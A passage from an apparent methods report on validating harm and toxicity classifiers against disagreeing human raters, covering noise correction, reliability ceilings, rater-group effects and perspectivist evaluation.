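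Clearer instructions can resolve confusion about the task and some of the overlap between categories, but probably not most disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were attributed to pure error.

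Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, tested whether the choice of definition affects agreement between raters. They took texts from existing collections of Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia posts and had US crowd workers label them again under one of five short definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive or hateful language, or a catch-all for any of these. The instructions gave the same examples under every definition. Agreement was low under all five and varied between repetitions, perhaps partly because each repetition used different texts. The toxicity and catch-all definitions gave the steadiest results, but even their alphas stayed below 0.5. Agreement on tweets from a hate-speech collection was steadier when raters judged them for toxicity than for hate speech.

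The definition also affected how accurate a classifier appeared. Korre and colleagues trained one on the hate-speech collection, and it matched 82% of the original labels on new tweets from the same source. It matched 75% of the new labels for toxicity but only 64% of those for hate speech, which it was trained to detect. The test apparently used only about 50 tweets per definition, so the gap between 75% and 64% could be chance, but the drop from 82% to 64% is harder to explain that way.

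These results agree with Röttger's experiment, in which detailed guidelines made raters agree far more often but a short definition did not. Training and detailed instructions do not always have such a large effect. The students who labelled *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) had both, but their alpha for toxicity was 0.56, within the range of earlier datasets (0.46, 0.51 and 0.64), though those used different texts. Guidelines seem to help most when they specify how to label particular cases. A researcher who wants raters' own opinions should explain the question clearly but let the raters decide those cases themselves.

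*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which part of the rating instructions is causing trouble before rewriting them. The method breaks each category into yes-or-no criteria and has several raters answer all of them. Agreement that a rare feature is absent can hide disagreement about when it is present, so the method checks each criterion only on texts where at least a minimum number of raters said "yes". If votes on those texts are often split, the criterion may be unclear. If criteria from two categories often apply to the same text, asking for a single category forces an arbitrary choice. In the paper's own test, on sales documents, nearly half of the sentences to which any category applied fell into more than one. A safety team could test a draft policy in the same way on a few hundred replies. The team would still have to read the texts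 and talk to the raters, because a split vote alone would not show whether the wording was vague or opinion was divided.

Raters' comments can reveal concerns that the categories leave out. In *Just a strange pic*, a study of AI-generated images, raters could explain their answers. The form covered bias, sexual content and violence, but many of the 5,372 comments were about something else. Raters described fear 233 times, most often about images they had marked as violent and next most often about images they had marked as not harmful. Some found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions did not mention image quality. Others judged the prompt as well as the image and remarked that a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. Two raters could agree about such an image and still label it differently because one was rating the prompt.

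Adding a question about the prompt, or asking for a main and a secondary concern, would remove some of this disagreement. The comments help identify what the form is missing, but they are less reliable for estimating how many raters want it added, because a third of the raters never commented and 90 raters wrote at least a third of all the comments.

### Estimating the views behind the labels

Even after these precautions, the labels will contain mistakes that no one can identify individually. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many there are and corrects the overall distribution of labels without removing any raters. It evaluates a classifier against each rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they rated the same item repeatedly, attentively and with no memory of their earlier answers.

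The calculation starts from repeated items. Let *p* be the probability that a rater gives a label other than their primary one, which the paper calls a flip. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-disagreement *r* is therefore

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

The Jigsaw data contain 100,696 repeated labels. Few people rated any one comment more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by the share of "toxic" votes and calculated one *r* for each group. Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, *r* was 0.291, so *p* is about 0.176.

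The next step is to correct the votes. If *q* is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the share of "toxic" votes one expects to see is *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For a comment with 6 "toxic" votes out of 10, the corrected toxic share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%. The correction raises the share because random flips pull votes towards an even split. The paper reports 54% toxic and 28% not toxic for the same example because it leaves the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. Dividing 54 and 28 by their sum gives 66% and 34%, the same answer apart from rounding. If the minority's share of the votes is smaller than *p*, the method treats the comment as unanimous.

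Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected distribution and score the classifier against all of them. The correction for attenuation, explained in the next section, adjusts the validity coefficient instead of the labels.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement in Abercrombie's study was noise. If raters flip from their usual answers at random, and equally often, two raters with the same usual answer disagree when exactly one of them flips, and two with opposite usual answers disagree unless exactly one flips. Raters disagreed with themselves 25.5% of the time and with each other 35.8% of the time, so the share of pairs with different usual answers would be (0.358 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.51), or about 21%. More than half of the disagreement between raters would therefore remain if everyone always gave their usual answer.

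### What a perfect majority predictor can achieve

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and so would score perfectly against the usual gold labels. The table shows its scores against individual labels, before and after the correction for flips.

ROC AUC, the measure suggested earlier for comparing regions, is the probability that a classifier scores a toxic item above a non-toxic one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Here each rater's label counts separately. Precision is the share of labels on flagged comments that are "toxic", and recall is the share of all "toxic" labels that are on flagged comments.

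| Task | Measure | Individual labels | Primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Precision | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Recall | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of ambiguous words | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
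| Objects in images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the Jigsaw precision as 0.734, which is the ROC AUC.)

A recall of 0.494 means that slightly more than half of the raters' "toxic" opinions concern comments that the majority considers acceptable. A classifier that perfectly copied the majority label would leave all of those comments up. Flips explain only a small part of this disagreement. Scoring that classifier against individual raters instead of the majority lowers its ROC AUC from 1 to 0.697, and removing the estimated flips raises it by only 0.037. The method does not heavily penalise the tasks involving objects and ambiguous words, because people mostly agree about them.

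Gordon and colleagues also tested a real model built on a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 against the majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. The design predates today's language models, but a better classifier would still be scored against raters who disagree with one another.

The paper describes the perfect majority predictor's results as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. A yes-or-no prediction treats a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that 10% do, whereas a graded score can rank the first above the second. Suppose 10% of raters call a third of the comments toxic, 40% call another third toxic, and 90% call the rest toxic. Predicting the majority label gives a ROC AUC of 0.79 against the individual labels, but scoring each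 comment by its share of "toxic" raters gives 0.86. The ROC AUC of 0.734 is therefore an upper limit for a system that only decides whether to remove a comment, not for one that outputs a degree of toxicity.

### Testing the assumptions

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on the part of the Jigsaw data where the same person had labelled a comment at least three times. This gave 2,662 rater-comment pairs across 577 comments. They treated each person's most frequent answer to a comment as the true primary label, then kept one of that person's answers at random and tried to recover the true labels from those. The estimated *p* was 0.112, close to the observed 0.101. The correction moved the perfect majority predictor's accuracy 27.4% closer to its true value and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer, leaving most of the error in both. Comments that the same person rated three or more times may also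 differ from the rest of the data.

The formula assumes that flips are random and equally likely in both directions. Harm ratings could easily violate this, because raters probably overlook a subtle insult more often than they imagine one. Suppose 40% of raters would normally call a comment toxic but miss the insult 30% of the time, and the other 60% never call it toxic. The observed share of "toxic" votes will be 28%. Self-disagreement will average 16.8%, which gives a *p* of about 0.09 and a corrected share of 23%. The correction therefore lowers the estimate when it should raise it towards 40%. The formula also has no solution for anyone who contradicts themselves more than half the time, such as one of Abercrombie's raters, who repeated only 20% of their labels despite passing every attention item.

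Another assumption is that each rater has one stable view. In the language-inference study, where people could choose several labels at once, they chose only one in 83% of responses, so most seemed to have a clear opinion. But a fair number did not, and judgments of harm may be less settled than judgments of logic. Gordon and colleagues accept that a person who wavers might be content with either decision, so counting one of their answers as wrong would be too harsh. A yes-or-no form hides their ambivalence by forcing a choice, and the same problem affects AI judges. Other raters will change their minds permanently. Asking a third time would help identify them, since someone who answers "toxic", "not toxic" and "not toxic" is more likely to have changed their mind than someone who returns to "toxic".

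Many datasets contain no repeated items. For these, Gordon and colleagues estimate *p* with singular value decomposition, which recommendation systems use to predict a person's ratings from those of similar people, and they count labels that the model mispredicts as flips. On the Jigsaw data the estimate was 0.163, not far from the 0.122 they obtained from repeats, but on the adult-content data it was 0.226 against 0.054, about four times too high. The technique would also count a rater's stable opinion as carelessness if no similar rater shared it. Repeating some items is therefore well worth the extra labelling. The 62.6% figure for credibility depends entirely on this weaker estimate.

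Finally, the method assumes that the raters resemble the people who will use the product. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this assumption matters more for their measure than for the usual one, because a majority vote can hide small differences between populations.

### Newer ways to tell error from opinion

Later methods try to separate several causes at once. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as

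*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the rater's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. This version assumes one truth for everybody, so a rater who is consistently strict counts as wrong. In a second version, the true label can differ between raters. Chew and colleagues also offer a test of which version fits a dataset better, though they tried it on language inference rather than harm. Repeated ratings remain essential, because otherwise an unusual opinion about one item looks the same as a slip.

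Methods such as MACE can mistake a minority with consistent views for bad raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this by estimating a separate true label for each group of raters, along with each person's reliability. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's labels with a quarter as much data as it had for the majority. But its accuracy was lower for the minority, and fell by another 4% on average as the rate of careless answers rose to 25%. Researchers also have to specify the groups in advance, so the method does little for a dissenter whose views differ from those of their group.

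A more direct approach is to ask raters for their reasons. Each label in the VariErr dataset, which Chew and colleagues also used, has an explanation, and a second round of judging checked whether the explanation supported the label (*EVADE*, 2025). A label without a valid explanation is probably an error, while two conflicting labels with valid explanations are real disagreement. Collecting and judging explanations takes far more time than collecting labels alone, so a safety team could do it only for the items on which raters are most divided. The team would also have to tell the judges to assess only whether the reason fits the label, because someone who thinks a joke is harmless may otherwise reject every explanation of why it is harmful.

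## Computing a validity coefficient and its upper limit

Once a researcher has dealt with careless raters, the remaining labels can serve as a criterion. Computing the validity coefficient then takes one line of code, but interpreting it is harder because raters disagree, so even a perfect safety score cannot reach a coefficient of 1. The upper limit depends on how many raters judged each item and which population they represent.

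### From ratings to a coefficient

A researcher usually averages the ratings of each comment and correlates those averages with the classifier's scores:

*r* = (covariance of scores and average ratings) / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of average ratings).

The covariance is positive when comments with above-average scores also tend to have above-average ratings. Dividing it by both standard deviations, which measure spread, removes the units, so the researcher can compare scores between 0 and 1 with ratings on a five-point scale.

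Another sample of comments would give a somewhat different coefficient. Its standard error is roughly (1 − *r*²) / √*n*, where *n* is the number of comments. With 350 comments and a coefficient of 0.50, this is 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.58. Ten times as many comments would narrow the interval to about 0.475 to 0.525, but would not remove the effect of disagreement between raters. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that errors of measurement lower the observed correlation below the true one, and that adding observations does not correct this.

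### Deriving the ceiling

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea of reliability in a 1904 paper, according to the Personality Project, a website about personality research. Reliability is the share of variation in the labels that would recur if comparable raters repeated the rating. Spearman's attenuation formula shows how unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion).

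A classifier that always gives the same comment the same score has a reliability of 1, so only the criterion's unreliability can lower the observed correlation below the true one. Because the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the ceiling on the observed correlation is the square root of the criterion's reliability.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives a short proof. Let *Y* be a comment's average rating from the raters who happened to judge it, and let *T* be the average it would get from everyone those raters represent. Then

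*Y* = *T* + *e*,

where *e* is the difference due to the choice of raters. If *e* averages zero and is unrelated to *T*, the variance of *Y* is the variance of *T* plus the variance of *e*, and reliability is var(*T*) / var(*Y*). A perfect score would equal *T*. Its covariance with *Y* would be var(*T*), because *e* contributes nothing, so

*r* = var(*T*) / √(var(*T*) × var(*Y*)) = √(var(*T*) / var(*Y*)) = √reliability.

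Uto also tested the result on simulated essays whose true marks were known. At one level of rater error, perfect predictions correlated at 0.897 with the simulated ratings, and the formula gave a ceiling of 0.901.

The error term *e* covers every reason one panel's average differs from the population's, including sincere opinions, so it is broader than the accidental flips that Gordon and colleagues estimated. Their upper limits apply to yes-or-no decisions scored against individual raters.

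### Adding raters

Averaging more raters makes the labels more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910 according to the explainer *Spearman Brown*, gives the reliability of an average of *n* raters from the reliability ρ of one rater:

reliability of the average = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In Kumar's toxicity data, for example, alpha is 0.27 and most comments have about five ratings. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, five raters together have a reliability of 1.35 / 2.08, or about 0.65.

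| Raters per comment | Reliability of the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If a classifier had a coefficient of 0.50 against the five-rater averages, dividing by the ceiling would give 0.50 / 0.81, or about 0.62. This calculation, called the correction for attenuation, estimates how well the classifier would agree with the average of an unlimited number of comparable raters. It also increases the margin of error, from 0.08 to about 0.10 with 350 comments, not counting uncertainty in the reliability estimate. If that estimate is too low, the corrected coefficient can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, with an observed coefficient of 0.60 and an estimated reliability of 0.30, dividing 0.60 by the square root of 0.30 gives 1.10. Spearman (1910) acknowledged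 that his formula had met with much opposition.

A published alpha only approximates single-rater reliability. Its value depends on how the rating scale is treated, and the version that treats ratings as evenly spaced numbers comes closest to what Spearman-Brown requires. Alpha also counts differences in raters' general strictness as disagreement. This is appropriate when different people rate different comments, because a comment that happens to get strict raters will have a higher average. But in DICES-350 every rater judged every conversation, so a strict rater raises all the averages equally. This doesn't affect a correlation, so alpha probably understates the reliability of those averages.

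The formula also works when ratings are averaged instead of reduced to a majority vote. Suppose the share of people who would call a comment toxic is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The averages of two separate panels of five would then correlate at 0.71, but their majority votes would correlate at only 0.57. Voting lowers the ceiling on the validity coefficient from 0.85 to 0.75 because it discards the size of the majority. A researcher with the individual ratings should therefore average them if the score is graded.

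### A precise average of people who disagree

The ceiling can be high even when raters disagree. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive in which about 80 trained raters judged the English of 140 speakers. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was 0.371 and that of the average was 0.979, which gives a ceiling of 0.99. Yet pairs of individual raters correlated at only 0.393 on average. Similarly, using a hundred of Kumar's raters instead of five would give a very precise estimate of their average opinion of a comment, but the raters would disagree just as much.

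Agreement between two raters is a poor substitute for the ceiling, although researchers often use it as one. Uto distinguishes the ceiling from what a typical rater could achieve. If ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρₙ the reliability of the averaged labels, a new rater's judgments should correlate with those labels at about √(ρ₁ × ρₙ). For Kumar's data, this is √(0.27 × 0.65), or about 0.42. A classifier with a coefficient of 0.50 would match the five-rater averages better than a typical new rater would, but it would still be far below the ceiling of 0.81.

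The gap also appears in real essay marks. For one collection of essays by English learners, each marked by two raters, Uto estimated an average ceiling of 0.82 in quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A typical rater could be expected to reach 0.58, and the two raters agreed with each other at only 0.50. A standard language model fine-tuned on marked essays reached 0.54, so it agreed with the averaged marks more closely than the raters agreed with each other.

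Many people judged each speech, so Uehara could check the formula for a typical rater. The formula predicted a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the average, and the measured value was 0.62. Uehara's automated fluency scorer reached 0.82, agreeing with the average better than 81% of the raters did. A claim that a score "beats human raters" therefore means less when the raters disagree a lot, because a single rater's judgments then correlate only weakly with the average.

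Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both a typical-rater comparison and a ceiling for a subjective social judgment. They asked 304 Americans how likely people are to use phrases such as "short hair" of a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They computed the typical-rater figure by correlating each person's answers with the average of everyone else's, and the ceiling by taking the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings. Safety researchers could do the same with any dataset that keeps each rater's labels.

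### Estimating reliability from individual ratings

The same individual labels give a better estimate of reliability than a published alpha does. One method is to divide each item's raters randomly into two halves, correlate the two sets of averages, and use Spearman-Brown to project the result to the full number of raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) did this with people's ratings of how safe images looked, averaging 7.4 ratings per image. The reliability was 0.525, which puts a ceiling of about 0.72 on the correlation (the paper prints 0.737). The score being tested correlated only 0.262 with the ratings, or about 0.36 after correction, so noisy ratings explain only a small part of the low correlation.

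An uneven number of raters complicates the estimate. In the Jigsaw data, where the number of raters varies greatly between comments, no single *n* fits the Spearman-Brown formula. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, offers an alternative that calculates the noise separately for each item:

ceiling = √(1 − average of (*s*² / *m*) / var(*Y*)),

where *m* is the number of ratings an item received, *s*² is the variance of those ratings, and var(*Y*) is the variance of the item averages. A comment with 2 "toxic" votes out of 3 has an *s*² of 0.333 and contributes 0.111 to the average noise. A comment with 6 out of 10 has an *s*² of 0.267 but contributes only 0.027. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

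To test the formula, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into two groups and compared the groups' average ratings. In a film dataset with 5 to 583 ratings per film, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.728. Cumlin's method predicted 0.719, while a standard reliability formula that assumes equal numbers of raters predicted 0.898. Anyone who used the standard formula would set the upper limit too high and mistake some of the noise in the ratings for error in the score.

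The ceiling can also vary within a dataset. Cumlin compared a model's predictions of the sound quality of speech recordings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.873 overall but only 0.392 for recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was also lower for those recordings, at 0.701 instead of 0.954. The corrected correlation was still only 0.56, so the drop came from both less reliable ratings and less accurate predictions. In harm ratings, the DICES crowd was fairly consistent about sexist conversations but not about personal insults. A safety classifier could therefore have a lower coefficient for insults even if it predicted average opinion equally well for both topics.

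### How the choice of items changes reliability

Reliability depends on the items as well as the raters. Suppose the single-rater reliability of 0.27 comes from a variance of 0.27 between comments and 0.73 from everything else. If the researcher keeps only contentious comments, the variance between them might fall to 0.09. The same raters would then have a reliability of 0.09 / 0.82, or about 0.11, and the ceiling for five raters would fall from 0.81 to 0.62. Psychometricians call this range restriction. Adding many obviously harmless comments would have the opposite effect. This dependence on the items is one reason not to borrow a reliability figure from another dataset.

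Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* how misleading a reliability figure can be. Classical test theory divides a measurement into a true score and an error. Zhu constructed short science answers with known correct marks and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mark them against checklists of ten points. KR-20, a reliability measure that describes how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

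Taking 0.52 as the reliability of the correct marks gives a ceiling of 0.72, but those marks contained no errors, and a perfect score could match them exactly. KR-20 is low here because an answer that contains one checklist point does not necessarily contain the others. When Zhu held the rate of marking errors at 4.72% in simulations and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

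A researcher could easily make the same mistake with safety ratings by calculating a ceiling from how consistently the 16 questions in DICES-350 rank the conversations. A ceiling depends on whether another set of raters would give the same labels, and consistency across questions is little evidence of that. Zhu recommends reporting how much the items vary alongside any reliability coefficient, and calculating the same coefficient on correct labels where they exist. The second check is usually impossible with contested harm ratings, because no labels are accepted by everyone as correct.

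### Raters from more than one group

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement as if it came from interchangeable raters. Uto warns that when raters share a bias, as members of one group may, averaging their ratings does not remove it, and the real upper limit may be lower than the calculated one.

Generalizability theory deals with this by dividing the variation in ratings into several sources. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) applies the theory to a test of teachers' knowledge. It calls these sources facets and replaces the "true score" with a "universe score", the average over all the conditions to which the researcher wants to generalise. The researcher therefore has to specify those conditions, which for harm ratings could be all members of one group or of many groups.

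Suppose the ratings have a total variance of 1, divided as follows:

- 0.30 comes from differences between items that all groups see in the same way.
- 0.10 comes from items that some groups find more harmful than others do (item-by-group variance).
- 0.60 comes from differences between individuals in the same group, including inconsistent answers.

The formulas in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divide each source of error by the number of conditions that the researcher averages over. With *g* groups and *n* raters in total, spread evenly,

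reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 / *g* + 0.60 / *n*).

| Raters for each item | Reliability for the wider population | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from one group | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 from each of five groups | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 100 from one group | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 25 from each of four groups | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10 from each of ten groups | 0.95 | 0.97 |

However many people a researcher recruits from one group, the reliability cannot exceed 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, and the ceiling on the validity coefficient cannot exceed 0.87. Four groups of 25 give much higher reliability than one group of 100 at the same cost.

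A researcher who recruited raters from only one group would mistake the item-by-group differences for ordinary differences between items, so the reliability of a single rater would appear to be 0.40. Spearman-Brown then gives a reliability of 0.985 for 100 raters, which puts the upper limit on the validity coefficient at 0.99. These figures are correct for that group's average opinion but much too high for the wider population's.

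The table treats the groups as a sample from many possible groups. If the population consisted of exactly four equal groups and the researcher recruited from all four, the differences between them would be part of the average being measured, and the reliability of four panels of 25 would rise from 0.91 to 0.98. The right calculation depends on whether the researcher wants to draw conclusions about groups that did not take part.

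Normalised cross-replication reliability, which Unofficial Google Data Science describes, estimates how similar two groups' average opinions are. It divides the agreement between the groups by the square root of the product of their internal reliabilities. In the invented example, this is 0.30 / √(0.40 × 0.40), or 0.75. In the *D3CODE* ratings, alpha was 0.142 among raters in Sub-Saharan Africa, and their agreement with raters elsewhere was 0.104. If alpha among the other raters was about 0.11, the two averages would correlate at 0.104 / √(0.142 × 0.11), or about 0.83. The groups in the invented example therefore apparently differ somewhat more than these regions do.

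*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows that adding more test sentences cannot make up for having too few raters. Three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to accompany 290 sentences. Differences in how strict the raters were made up 29.1% of the random variation, and disagreements about particular sentences made up another 22.9%. The study calculates that comparing the models with a reliability of 0.8 would require 27 raters. With only three, no number of extra sentences would raise the reliability to that level.

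Such calculations also need enough data to estimate each source of variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used generalizability theory to examine whether five AI models would keep their relative safety under other benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). The estimated reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A study of harm ratings can estimate the variation more precisely if several groups have each judged hundreds of items. However, item-by-group variance will be hard to distinguish from individual disagreement without enough raters from each group.

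### Three rater pools and one score

Correcting for attenuation estimates how well a score agrees with the average opinion of a population, but there may be no group that holds that opinion. If groups A and B are the same size, and nearly everyone in A rates a joke 1 out of 5 for harm while nearly everyone in B rates it 5, the average is about 3. A score of 3 would match that average but not the opinion of either group.

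The make-up of the pool can also change a coefficient when the labels contain no noise at all. Suppose a score correlates at 0.80 with the average judgments of group A and at 0.40 with those of group B, and the two groups' judgments correlate at 0.50. The researcher standardises each group's judgments, so that both have the same mean and spread, and combines them with weight *w* on A. The coefficient against the combined labels is

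*r* = (*w* *r*ᴬ + (1 − *w*) *r*ᴮ) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r*ᴬᴮ),

where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the score's correlations with the two groups and *r*ᴬᴮ is the correlation between the groups. The numerator is a weighted average of the two coefficients. The denominator is the standard deviation of the combined labels, which is below 1 because the groups' differences partly cancel.

| Weight on group A | Weight on group B | Validity coefficient |
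|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.46 |

With equal weights, the coefficient is 0.60 / √0.75, or 0.69. Each item's score is the same in all three cases. A developer who changed rater suppliers could see the coefficient fall from 0.80 to 0.46 and spend months looking for a fault in the classifier.

Correcting for attenuation would not help, because all three sets of labels are perfectly reliable. Adding raters would only make each coefficient more precise. The effect resembles the regional differences in Perspective's correlations, except that the example excludes noise and differences in thresholds.

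If the researcher averages the raw ratings, the weights in the formula may not match each group's share of the raters. Suppose half the raters are from group A and half from group B, but group A's ratings are twice as spread out. Group A's judgments then have an effective weight of two-thirds, and the coefficient rises from 0.69 to 0.76. A group that habitually chooses extreme numbers would therefore have more influence over the criterion.

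A mixed pool can produce a higher coefficient than either group alone. If the score correlated at 0.60 with each group's judgments, and the two groups' judgments correlated at 0.50 with each other, the coefficient against an equal mixture would be 0.60 / √0.75, or 0.69. Averaging reduces the differences between the groups and keeps what they share, which the score may predict better. A company could therefore accurately report a coefficient of 0.69 for its users as a whole when the coefficient for each group is only 0.60.

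### Noise around a true level, or the opinion of a population

Whether to correct for disagreement depends on what the coefficient should represent. On one view, each item has a single true level of harm, and the labels are noisy measurements of it. On the other, a coefficient always refers to a particular population, and disagreement can be part of what the researcher wants to measure. Personnel psychologists have long had the same dispute about supervisors' ratings of employees.

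*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, a meta-analysis, found an average reliability of 0.52 between supervisors rating overall performance. If that is the right reliability, the upper limit on an employment test's validity coefficient is 0.72, and correction raises a coefficient of 0.40 to 0.55. The same study found that two supervisors always agreed less with each other than one supervisor did with their own earlier ratings. Some of the difference between supervisors recurs when they rate again, so carelessness cannot explain all of it.

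Murphy and DeShon argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that such lasting differences between raters are not measurement error. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000) that correlations between raters do measure reliability. They objected that Murphy and DeShon's argument led to the radical conclusion that psychologists could apply neither classical test theory nor generalizability theory to job ratings. Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, described part of the disagreement as a choice of model. Schmidt and colleagues treat raters as parallel tests, meaning interchangeable versions of the same measurement, while generalizability theory allows raters to differ in lasting ways.

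The choice can change a corrected coefficient considerably. Suppose five raters in the invented example come from one group, and that 0.35 of the 0.60 individual variance is stable opinion and 0.25 changes between occasions. A score has an observed coefficient of 0.50 against the raters' average.

| What it would mean to repeat the rating | Reliability | Ceiling | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
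| Ask the same five people again | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Ask five other people from the same group | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Ask five people from another group | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

All three rows use the same scores and labels. The correction grows as the researcher counts more of the disagreement as noise. The coefficient of 0.66 is the highest, but it describes agreement with an average across many groups, and all five raters came from one group.

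The best argument for assuming a true level is that some questions have a right answer. A chatbot's advice about a dose of medicine may be dangerous whatever the raters think, and a clear written policy can settle whether a post breaks it. Correction also makes studies easier to compare. A classifier with a true correlation of 0.62 would have an observed coefficient of about 0.45 with three of Kumar's raters per comment and about 0.61 with a hundred. Without correction, the same classifier would appear better if its developer could afford more raters.

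*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes this approach to automated checks of whether an answer is correct. It treats human labels as fallible and corrects for known human error rates. As a safety example, suppose 20% of replies are truly unsafe, and human raters flag 80% of these and 10% of the safe ones. They will flag 24% of all replies, but only two-thirds of the flagged replies will be truly unsafe. A perfect classifier would therefore appear to miss a third of the unsafe replies. Correcting for the raters' error rates would recover the classifier's true accuracy.

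That correction requires the classifier's mistakes to be independent of the raters' mistakes, both among replies that are really unsafe and among those that are really safe. If the classifier and the raters overlook the same subtle insults, their mistakes are correlated and the classifier will look better than it is. The researcher also has to know the raters' error rates, which requires another way of establishing the truth, and there is no such way for most judgments of offensiveness.

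The argument for naming a population is strongest in such cases. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* that differences between sources of job ratings are part of the criterion, not rater bias. A manager and a colleague may see different sides of an employee's work, so averaging away their differences would lose information about performance. Similarly, a joke can be harmless to one group and hurtful to another. Under Perspective's definition of toxicity, both reactions are facts about the joke, and it is hard to say what other "true toxicity" the raters are trying to estimate.

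Taken too far, this view would give every rater a separate criterion and leave a company with thousands of coefficients. It would also let careless labels pass as unusual opinions. Naming a population avoids both problems, because the researcher can treat a few raters as a noisy sample of that population and correct for the sampling. The correction is misleading when the researcher generalises to people the raters do not represent. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, criticise the routine correction of employment-test results for unreliable criteria, so the dispute continued at least 15 years after the exchange between Murphy and Schmidt.

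For harm ratings, the assumption of a true level works best when raters are applying a rule that settles the case. When they are giving opinions, they are hard to treat as parallel tests, because there is evidence of lasting differences between individuals and groups. A corrected coefficient is still useful then if it is reported with the observed one and with a statement of whose average opinion it concerns. For Kumar's ratings, a coefficient corrected from 0.50 to 0.62 would concern the average opinion of people like the Americans who took part.

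## Scoring against many judgments instead of one label

A validity coefficient compares a score with one number for each item, such as the average rating, even when nobody holds the average opinion. Evaluators can instead keep every label and measure how well a system predicts all of them. But if the system has to act on an item, somebody must still decide whose label it should follow.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

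Perspectivists favour this alternative. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item but reduce them to one before training or testing a model, for example by a weighted vote or a meeting of the raters. In the strong form, they keep all the labels throughout. If ten people rated a comment, a weak perspectivist would keep the ten labels in the data but test a classifier against a single combined label, while a strong perspectivist would test whether the classifier could predict the ten labels.

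Sirotkina links each form to a belief about truth. In this account, weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it, while strong perspectivism assumes that several answers can be correct for different groups. But someone can use a procedure without holding the belief linked to it. A platform may doubt that there is any correct answer about a joke and still need a single label, because it has to either remove the joke or leave it up.

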